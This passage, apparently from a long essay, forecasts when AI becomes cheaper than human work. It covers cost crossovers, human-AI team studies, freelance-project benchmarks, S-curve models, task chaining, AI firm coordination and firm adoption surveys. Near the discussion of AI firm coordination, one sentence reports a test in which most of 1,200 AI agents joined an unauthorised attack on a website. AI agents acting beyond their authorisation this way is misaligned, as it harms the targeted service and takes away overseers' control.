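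Reviewers may also stop too early because they trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs of nine figures each against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A study that recorded only the time taken would have counted the reduced checking as a gain. The experiment provides little evidence about human reviewers. It also only partly supports the model, because the AI reviewer tended to check everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually.

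### Which tasks were worth automating

Studies of AI "exposure" assess whether AI could do a task, usually without considering what it would cost. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, included the cost for computer vision tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They selected 420 vision tasks from a US government database of occupations and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building such a system and running it for five years, and compared this with the wages firms pay for the task. Only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating.

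Their example of a task that isn't worth automating is checking ingredients in a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time on it. A camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year, much less than the system would cost. The bakery would be too small to justify the system, however well the camera worked. If the system cost $72,000 a year, a bakery would need 25 bakers to break even.

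That result dates from a period when a firm had to train a vision system for each task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues note in a successor study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), that firms increasingly start from general models that are already good enough for some tasks. Their analysis also lets firms automate part of a task, because going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy. In their model, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation, when each firm builds its own system. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves the whole economy. The two studies model costs too differently for the drop from 23% to 11% to count as a trend.

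Li and colleagues argue that the same economics applies to language models, but all their estimates are for vision. There still seems to be no equally detailed estimate for language models. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) covers a wider range of technology and counts a task as exposed only if current systems can do a substantial part of it well enough, reliably enough and at a low enough effective cost. It rates each task separately for each country, which makes sense because wages differ. If wages are a fifth as high, the person in the first example costs $20 and the check $6, but the AI still costs $2, so the success rate the AI needs to be cheaper rises from 32% to 40%.

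### How fast the price of a task falls

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Token prices are easy to find but are a poor guide to what a task costs, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. *Token Arena* (2026) combines all three:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens used / accuracy

Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens on a question and is right 80% of the time. A correct answer costs 2.5 cents. A new model charges $2 per million tokens but uses 30,000 tokens on the question and is right 90% of the time, so a correct answer costs 6.7 cents. The price of a correct answer has nearly tripled even though the token price has fallen by 80%. The formula also leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct.

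For longer jobs, even the number of tokens is hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found large differences in token costs between programming problems and between repeated runs of the same problem. Agents also feed the same material back into the model repeatedly, which makes this work much more expensive than ordinary chat about code.

Estimates of the price trend differ widely. Epoch AI found that the token price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also accounted for the number of tokens used and found a slower decline, of roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Its estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, is based on 13 data points, and the interval ranges from a 32-fold fall to a rise in price. The paper also found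 that running the best model available became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching a given score fell.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much smaller fall. Zhu's index compares the listed token prices of models at equal capability. It fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The first version, from August 2026, also reported a result per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. Its token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had applied to all the earlier months. Every interval for the price per task also includes both a fall and a rise.

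The revised study therefore leaves open whether Gundlach and colleagues are right about the price of a task. Gundlach and colleagues also follow a buyer who always switches to the best value for a given score, while Zhu follows the whole market. A customer who stayed with the same model would have seen its price fall by only about 7% a year. Switching doesn't explain the whole gap, though, since the per-token price of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year.

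A newer Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman supports the view that costs fall fast for buyers who keep switching models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. The decline slowed from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a performance level was new to 32% a quarter (under 5-fold a year) two years later. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives their most striking example, a score on GPQA Diamond that cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. They warn that companies may train models for these tests and that real users don't constantly switch models, so few employers will save as much.

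The disagreement matters most for abilities that are new and expensive. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run o3 at its highest setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Suppose a person would solve one for $5. If the AI's price falls by a factor of r each year, it will match the person's price after ln(3,000/5) / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait until AI costs $5 |
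|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 2.8 years |
| 5-fold | 4 years |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's token index) | 12.5 years |

For the $2 attempt with a $30 check, all four rates give nearly the same cost crossover, because almost all the cost is the reviewer's time. A forecaster should find out which cost is largest before choosing a price trend.

### When a person and AI together beat either alone

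Between the date when AI becomes useful for a task and the date when it no longer needs help, a person working with AI may do better than either would alone, but experiments suggest that this isn't the usual result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If results follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results.

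Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. This difference matters for forecasting, and the average doesn't show it.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effects measure that shortfall, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The interval for the shortfall, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier one, so teams haven't clearly got worse. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. *AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to describe models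 that are no longer the best.

A little arithmetic shows why a person's help can turn into a hindrance. Suppose AI is right with probability q, and a reviewer corrects a share a of its errors but spoils a share b of its correct answers. The reviewer improves the result only if

a / b > q / (1 − q)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. She raises accuracy by 9 percentage points if the AI is right 60% of the time, but lowers it by 1.5 points if the AI is right 90% of the time, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Her review starts to lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

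The calculation applies when the person can overrule the AI on every answer. Splitting the work avoids the problem if the person and the AI each do the parts they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

Chess is the best-known example of such a period. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The point at which people stopped helping is less clear. As programs improved, players had fewer mistakes to correct. A leading program today probably gains nothing from a grandmaster's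 advice in an ordinary game, but that is an inference from ratings, which measure how the two perform as opponents rather than as partners.

To show that the period has ended for a task, researchers would have to give the same work to people alone, AI alone and the two together, and count the errors in the results. The people should have practice with the AI, and the test should include the best way known to divide the work between them. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, as in the comparison with superforecasters. If a check costs $30 and an error $1,000, the test has to rule out an improvement of more than 3 percentage points. With accuracy around 95%, that takes at least 400 tasks in each group.

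The answer can still differ between two employers using the same AI, because an error may cost one of them more. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct answers. She raises accuracy by 1.55 percentage points. If an error costs $1,000, each review saves $15.50 on average but costs $30, so the employer does better to use the AI alone. If an error costs $10,000, the same review saves $155 on average and is worth paying for.

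## Combining crossovers on many tasks

An economy contains thousands of tasks, each with its own crossover date. Whether those crossovers form a single event depends on how close together the dates are, and recent measurements give conflicting evidence. AI has improved slowly and evenly on short written tasks, but over about thirteen months it went from almost always failing at complete freelance projects to succeeding two times in five.

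### Thousands of written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways that AI might spread through work. In a crashing wave, models suddenly go from failing to succeeding at a group of tasks. In a rising tide, they get a little better at everything at once. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the two to standing on a beach, where a wave knocks a few people over but a tide rises around everyone.

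The MIT FutureTech researchers began with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They kept the 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least a tenth of the time needed. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

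Raters thought a manager would accept 60% of the answers without edits. They judged 50% to be at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% to be better.

Task length mattered surprisingly little. If a task takes a person ten times as long, the success rate falls from 60% to about 53%. It would fall to about 34% with the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's original tasks, which were mostly in software. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every length.

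Time horizons are a poor measure of progress here because task length hardly affects success, so a small improvement lets a model match its old success rate on a much longer task. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, but models' success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the pace continues, models will produce minimally sufficient answers 88 to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They expect models to beat an average worker 78 to 91% of the time. They treat these figures as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has.

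Shortening the tasks may have removed some of what makes long work hard. Each example had to fit into about 150 words, including all the necessary information, although the average one supposedly takes a person more than ten hours. Work that takes that long usually involves finding information, opening files and asking colleagues. Mertens and colleagues calculate that raters' time estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the flat curve. That rules out careless estimates as the main cause, but it doesn't test whether shortening the tasks made them easier.

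Crossovers can also come all at once even if AI's success rate rises gradually. An employer switches to AI when AI succeeds often enough to be cheaper than a person. If all tasks were equally hard and all employers needed the same success rate, every crossover would come on the same day. In the MIT data, though, success in mid-2024 ranged from about 67% on the shortest tasks to 44% on the longest. A gain of 10 points a year near the middle of the scale means the odds of success grow by about half each year. At that pace, the shortest tasks would pass 90% in early 2028 and the longest in mid-2030.

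Employers' requirements differ more than that. In the earlier example with a $30 check, AI had to succeed 32% of the time if a missed error cost $100, but 94% of the time if it cost $10,000. At the MIT pace, AI's success rate on a task takes almost nine years to rise from 32% to 94%. So even if AI were equally good at every task, differences in the cost of mistakes would spread the crossovers over most of a decade.

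### Complete projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Scale AI's *The Remote Labor Index* reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

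Scale AI published the launch results in the table. The next four rows come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Best results | Share of projects | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
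| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 of the projects. Some of the improvement since launch comes from the stronger harness that the Center for AI Safety used for its July tests. Anthropic published the 41.3% figure itself, and the other models in its table score between 18% and 21%. The choice of grader can change the scores. The Decoder reports that AI judges scored two of the July models about 2.5 to 3 times too high.

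At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the pay, or $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had earned. Its share of the pay was lower because its successful projects were worth about $290 each, compared with an average of $600 for all the projects. Agents did best at making sounds, logos and reports from a simple brief. About 46% of the failures were below professional quality and 36% were incomplete or had unusable parts, and some had both problems.

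In OpenAI's GDPval test that same autumn, by contrast, professionals rated the best model's work as good as or better than an expert's 47.6% of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds that these professionals had an average of fourteen years' experience, and that scores roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. So at the end of 2025, a forecaster could have said that AI matched people on nearly half of paid work or on one project in forty, depending on which collection of tasks they used.

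### Uneven capability

Averages like these combine tasks on which AI is far ahead of people with tasks on which it is far behind. Margondai and colleagues call this unevenness a jagged frontier. They find that on well-defined tasks with checkable answers, AI usually takes one or two years to go from well below expert level to matching it. In mathematics, for example, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but they needed days of computing and experts to translate the problems. A year later, its model scored 35, working in ordinary language and within the human time limit.

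They argue that people keep a clear advantage in long projects, unfamiliar problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples, and physical work. Some of their evidence is already out of date. They cite a score of under 5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which dates from the test's release in 2025. By late August 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated that the best models were better than the average person at abstract puzzles, though still worse than experts. They also use METR's original estimate of the doubling time for time horizons, seven months, which is about twice the latest estimate.

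The gap on physical tasks has more support. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Performance on long professional tasks is somewhere in between. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, the best model passes 45.9% of them but gets an overall score of 77.4%, which suggests that it does much of the work correctly on tasks it fails.

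Even a single new model can improve more on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as the next-best model on the Remote Labor Index. On the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, it scores 89.3%, compared with 87.2% for the next-best model. An employer who upgraded to it could see a large change in freelance design but hardly any in routine computer work.

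### How differences between tasks produce an S-curve

A simple model shows how separate crossovers combine. Suppose that the difficulty of tasks follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that AI capability C rises by the same amount every year. The share of tasks that AI has crossed is then

share = Φ((C − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Going from 16% to 84% means moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above it. If a standard deviation equals one year of progress, this takes two years. If it equals three years of progress, it takes six. The curve has the same S-shape as the chess player's expected score, but here it comes from differences between tasks.

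The Remote Labor Index gives a rough estimate of σ for freelance projects. A score of 2.5% is 1.96 standard deviations below the average, and 41.3% is 0.22 below it. AI covered the 1.74 standard deviations between them in 13 months, so one standard deviation equals about 7.5 months of progress. At that rate, scores would take 15 months to rise from 16% to 84% and would reach 84% in August 2027. That date depends on three different test set-ups and assumes that the remaining projects are not unusually hard.

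The MIT data imply much slower progress. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70% in 15 months. If the success rate is treated as the share of tasks crossed, one standard deviation takes about four and a half years, so going from 16% to 84% takes about nine years.

Part of the difference arises because each project combines many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. If AI succeeds at each step 69% of the time, it completes 2.5% of projects. A success rate of 83% per step gives about 16%, and 91.5% gives about 41%. These completion rates match the index scores in October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026. A gain of 22 percentage points on each step would therefore produce a sixteenfold increase in completed projects. The gain per step is still about twice as fast as in the MIT study, whose latest models date from August 2025,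 before nearly all of the improvement on the index.

The bell curve may be the wrong shape. The MIT researchers set aside about 37% of O*NET tasks, many of them physical. If text-based tasks crossed over within a few years and physical ones took ten years longer, the share of tasks that had crossed over would rise to about 63%, stall, and then rise again. Someone who fitted a single S-curve to the first rise would probably conclude that automation was nearly complete.

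### Steps that AI cannot speed up

The share of tasks crossed doesn't tell us how much more people can produce. If every step is necessary and AI makes a share s of the working time instantaneous, each unit of output takes only 1 − s of the original time. Output therefore rises to

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Eliminating 50% of the time doubles output, and eliminating 99% multiplies it by 100. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and the steps that remain are bottlenecks.

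If AI makes the automated steps only k times as fast, the multiple is 1/(1 − s + s/k). With a tenfold speedup on 99% of the work, output rises 9.2-fold instead of 100-fold. A 100-fold rise would require the automated steps to take essentially no time, including the time people spend giving instructions and checking results.

The next table combines this formula with the S-curve under three assumptions: all tasks take equally long, AI completes a task instantly once it has overtaken people at it, and people can move to the remaining tasks.

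| Years from the date when half the tasks have crossed | Share crossed if σ is one year's progress | Output | Share crossed if σ is three years' progress | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 1.02 times | 25% | 1.3 times |
| −1 | 16% | 1.2 times | 37% | 1.6 times |
| 0 | 50% | 2 times | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 84% | 6.3 times | 63% | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 98% | 44 times | 75% | 4 times |
| 3 | 99.9% | 740 times | 84% | 6.3 times |

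When σ is one year, the share of tasks crossed grows more slowly after the first year while output grows faster and faster. An observer who tracked only the share would think that automation was slowing down just as its largest effect began. This also makes the last few tasks very important to a forecast. If people had to keep 5% of the work, because of a law or because customers insisted, output could never rise more than 20-fold. (The same limit applies to the human steps in AI research.)

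The formula underestimates the gain if firms can avoid a slow step. For example, a maintenance company that can't speed up its weekly site visits might replace them with sensors. But the formula overestimates the gain if customers don't want more output. A translation firm that can work 20 times as fast may not find 20 times as many documents to translate.

### Chains of tasks

In the ten-step example, AI worked alone and a single error spoiled the project. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study how a firm would divide such work between people and AI. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, writes a report and presents the findings. In what they call a chain, AI could do the three middle steps in a row, and the data scientist would check only the report.

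If AI succeeds at the steps of a chain with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, and each attempt takes t minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often. The table applies the formula to ten identical steps that each take a person an hour by hand. Each attempt by AI takes 15 minutes of human time, however long the chain is.

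| AI's success rate on each step | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Person does everything | 600 minutes |
| 40% | AI does each step, with 10 checks | 375 minutes |
| 60% | Five chains of two steps | 208 minutes |
| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 92 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 43 minutes |

A small improvement in AI can abruptly change what a worker does without causing a jump in the firm's costs. At a success rate of about 87%, two chains become one and the last check in the middle of the project disappears. The time required still falls smoothly, because the two arrangements take equally long at that point.

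Chaining also lets AI take over a task before that task reaches its own cost crossover. Suppose AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, but a person can do step five in 12 minutes. Done on its own with AI, that step would take nearly 17 minutes of human time, so having the person do it would save time. But within the chain, giving step five to the person splits the chain and raises the total human time from 43 minutes to 60.

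A weak step has the opposite effect. If AI succeeds only 30% of the time at step five of ten and 90% of the time at the others, the best arrangement takes 98 minutes of human time instead of 43, and most of the increase is for that step. Uneven capability therefore delays automation more when the weak steps are scattered through a job than when they are all at one end. Demirer and colleagues compare preparing a lecture, where research, slides and examples are grouped together, with tutoring, where similar work alternates with questions from a student.

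They find some support for this in data on how people use Claude. The steps that AI performs tend to be next to each other, and people in occupations whose AI-suitable steps are scattered use AI for less of their work, even when the same share of steps is suitable. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps, which may have made some occupations look more orderly than they are. Their model assumes that failures are independent and that the final check finds them all, which is optimistic given the harm missed errors can do.

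The jumps largely average out across an economy if firms reach them at different times. Demirer and colleagues show that firms with abrupt changes can together have a smooth production function, because they use the same AI differently. The total would jump only if many firms were close to the same threshold.

### AI systems that work together

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind (2026), describes a threshold that could affect many firms at once. Its model separates competence, which is skill at individual tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers or AI copies work together. The researchers say their results are not forecasts.

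They first explain why AI could beat every individual and still lose to human teams. In their example, coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which is low if either skill is low. A coder or writer alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and scores 5. An AI with a skill of 3 at both would score 3, more than any individual but less than the team. Adding copies of that AI would not help, because they all have the same weaknesses.

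In the example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is competence and y is coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from coordinating with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers. The best size is 6 when y is 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, about 16 when y is 0.9, and 174 when y is 0.99.

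When y passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. In a large enough market, one giant AI firm then supplies almost everything. Higher competence alone doesn't have this effect, because it raises output per worker by the same proportion at every firm size. AI could therefore overtake people on one task after another without y passing 1, and y could pass 1 even if AI didn't get better at any single task.

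In the model, small markets still have room for human firms, because demand is too low for AI to benefit fully from its size. Imas and colleagues also note that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI suppliers would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

They argue that today's AI coordinates badly. They cite studies in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents made sequential planning 39 to 70% worse. They also cite a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which about 700 of 1,200 AI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. This example is less convincing because, although the attack was a serious failure of control, it also suggests that many copies can organise themselves.

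Nobody has measured y for real firms, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could give the same large project to different numbers of AI copies and compare their output. If ten times as many copies produced eight times as much, the exponent would be about 0.9. An exponent that stayed above 1 as the number of copies grew would be evidence that AI had passed the threshold.

### When the change is gradual and when it is sudden

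In this model, people could suddenly lose their jobs well before y reaches 1. In one example, Imas and colleagues hold AI's coordination at 0.96 and raise its task skills from 3 to 3.4. Specialists work alongside AI in the same firm, and their number falls gradually from 4.6 to zero. In another, they hold AI's skills at 4 and raise its coordination from 0.80. All twelve specialists work in human-only firms and keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper, the human-only firms close, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs.

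Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether mixing the two helps. If a mixed firm produces more than the average of an all-human and an all-AI firm, employers replace people a few at a time. If it produces less, firms use only people or only AI, and the cheaper kind of firm drives out the other. Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier finding that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone is weak evidence for a sudden change. However, their experiments tested individual decisions, and dividing up the work gave better results.

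The model's human firms also all close at the same time because they are identical. Real firms have different wages, customers and skills, so they would close at different times, just as farms took decades to replace their horses. The table lists the assumptions that matter most.

| Assumption about | Gradual change | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks for AI | Differences equal many years of progress | Differences equal a few months of progress |
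| Success rate that employers need | Varies widely with the cost of errors | Nearly the same everywhere |
| Steps in a job | Each is useful on its own | All are necessary, and AI masters the last few together |
| People and AI in one firm | Do better together | Do better apart |
| Costs of human firms | Differ from firm to firm | Nearly the same |
| Adding more AI copies | Output per copy eventually falls | Output per copy keeps rising |

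Falling wages might give warning of a sudden loss of jobs. When human-only and AI-only firms compete in the model, the wage equals the price of running an AI copy multiplied by a person's output and divided by a copy's output, but never falls below what people could get outside the industry. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour, a person produces 10 units an hour, and people could get $1 an hour elsewhere. The wage is $2 when a copy produces 5 units an hour, $1.25 when it produces 8, and $1 when it produces 10. Employment stays the same while the wage halves, but any further improvement in AI closes the human firms.

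## Comparing what AI can do with how much it is used

Some writers on AI think the crossover that matters is between what AI can do and how much people use it. Plotting both on one chart requires a common unit. A benchmark score of 80% and a survey in which 20% of firms use AI are percentages of different things, so it would mean nothing if the two lines crossed. The share of work tasks is a better unit. Capability is then the share that AI could do well enough, and adoption is the share for which people use it.

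In that unit, the curves for capability and use need never cross, because nobody can successfully use AI for a task it can't do. Successful use can at most catch up with capability. People can still use AI unsuccessfully, as when a lawyer files an AI-written brief full of invented cases.

A forecaster can still measure the gap between the curves on a given date. In principle, they can also measure the adoption lag, which is the time between AI becoming able to do a given share of tasks and people using it for that share. The same is true of the date when the main limit on use shifts from the technology to what organisations do with it.

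### Two S-curves six years apart

Suppose capability and adoption follow S-curves of the same shape, with adoption L years behind:

capability = σ(kt)

adoption = σ(k(t − L))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formulas for benchmark scores and time horizons, t is the number of years since AI became able to do half of all tasks, and k is the steepness. When k is 0.8 per year, each curve takes about five and a half years to go from 10% to 90%.

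The gap is widest halfway between the two midpoints, at t = L/2, where it equals tanh(kL/4). The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as kL/4 increases from 0. If the lag is six years, the widest gap is tanh(1.2), or 83 percentage points.

| Year | Tasks AI can do | Tasks people use it for | Gap in points | Tasks AI can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 8% | 0.1% | 8 | 92% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 | 50% |
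| 3 | 92% | 8% | 83 | 8% |
| 6 | 99% | 50% | 49 | 1% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 92% | 8 | 0.1% |

The lag is six years in every row, yet the gap grows tenfold and then shrinks. A change in the gap therefore doesn't show that organisations have become slower or faster.

The last two columns do cross. They divide the tasks people do without AI into those AI can't do and those it can do but people don't yet use it for. The second group becomes larger than the first about a week after year 0, when people still use AI for fewer than one task in a hundred. The main limit on AI use then shifts from capability to adoption, though the adoption figures alone show nothing unusual at that point.

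Real curves probably have different shapes. If the adoption curve had a steepness of 0.5 instead of 0.8, with the midpoints still six years apart, the lag would be 4.4 years at the 10% level and 7.6 years at the 90% level. Forecasters who estimate the lag should therefore state the level at which they measured it.

### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

In March 2026 Anthropic published research that came close to measuring both curves. For capability, it used 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could make each task in the O*NET database at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. For adoption, Anthropic used records of how people use Claude. It counts a feasible task as covered if people use Claude for it often enough at work, but gives only half credit when they work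 alongside Claude instead of handing the task over. It then averages the task scores in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasible share is 94% and the observed share is 33%. Taken at face value, this means AI can't help with 6% of the work, while 61% is feasible but unused, so the main limit in these jobs has already shifted from what AI can do to how much organisations use it. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage.

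The two shares are less comparable than they look. Tasks that people do alongside Claude get only half credit, so if people used it for every computing task but always worked this way, the observed share would be about 50%. The observed share can also be too high, because a task counts as covered once it appears often enough in Claude's traffic, even if most people in the occupation never use AI for it. The 75% for programmers therefore doesn't mean that AI is involved in three quarters of their work. The data also leave out other companies' models.

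The capability ratings have problems too. They describe the models of early 2023, and about 3% of Claude use is for tasks that the raters thought infeasible. Current models may also fail in practice at some tasks rated feasible. Anthropic lists this as one reason for the gap between rated capability and use, along with legal constraints and the need for particular software or for a person to check the result. For example, the raters marked authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it.

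The lag between capability and use depends on which year the 94% describes. With the S-curves above and a steepness of 0.8, shares of 94% and 33% are 4.3 years apart if both describe 2026. If the 94% describes early 2023, the lag is 7.3 years. That would also imply that AI could already do half of all computing work in mid-2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, which is absurd. Either the raters gave models credit for software that nobody had built yet, or capability rose much more steeply than adoption. We can't tell which from a single point on each curve.

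Anthropic found one sign that observed use is more informative than feasibility. For every additional 10 points of coverage, the US government's projection of an occupation's job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone have no such relationship with the projections. But the relationship is slight, and the projections are themselves forecasts.

### Asking firms

The main regular count of AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses, asks each to respond once every 12 weeks for a year, and publishes results every two weeks. About 10% responded during the period the paper covers.

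Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. EIG, an economic research group, points out that the old question left out many uses, including marketing materials, bookkeeping and brainstorming. The share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old question, and was 17.3% in November under the new one. The old trend would have added about half a percentage point in those two months, so almost all of the jump came from the change in wording.

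Growth has been steady since then. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to May. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* (2026) cites the office-rental company WeWork's analysis of the same survey, in which the national share rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July.

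S-curves fitted separately to each question both have a steepness of about 0.5 a year. On that curve, the change of wording raised measured use by as much as about 13 months of real growth would. A forecaster who joined the two series could therefore get a lag wrong by about 13 months. If the pace continues and every firm eventually adopts AI, half of American firms will use it by the beginning of 2029.

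For the next six months, firms' own plans may be a better guide. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. The following winter, the share planning to use it was 22%, very close to July's 21.7%. Firms haven't always been this accurate. TechInformed reports that adoption at first fell short of expectations, then exceeded them, and matched them in late 2025.

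### What counts as use

A firm that used a chatbot once to write an advertisement counts the same in the Census figures as one that has reorganized its work around AI. Large and small firms also count the same. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each don't, 10% of firms use AI, but 92% of employees work for a firm that does.

The table compares the Census figures with some alternatives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the share of individuals who use generative AI for work. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports a survey of executives published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (Tribune, 2026) covers 2,473 people who had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. The figure for working hours comes from *AI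 as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan.

| Measure of use in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Small businesses in the Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 | 86% |
| Firms using any AI technology, according to executives, winter 2025–26 | 78% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in the Census survey, weighted by employees, winter 2025–26 | 32% |
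| Firms in the Census survey, each counted once, winter 2025–26 | 18% |
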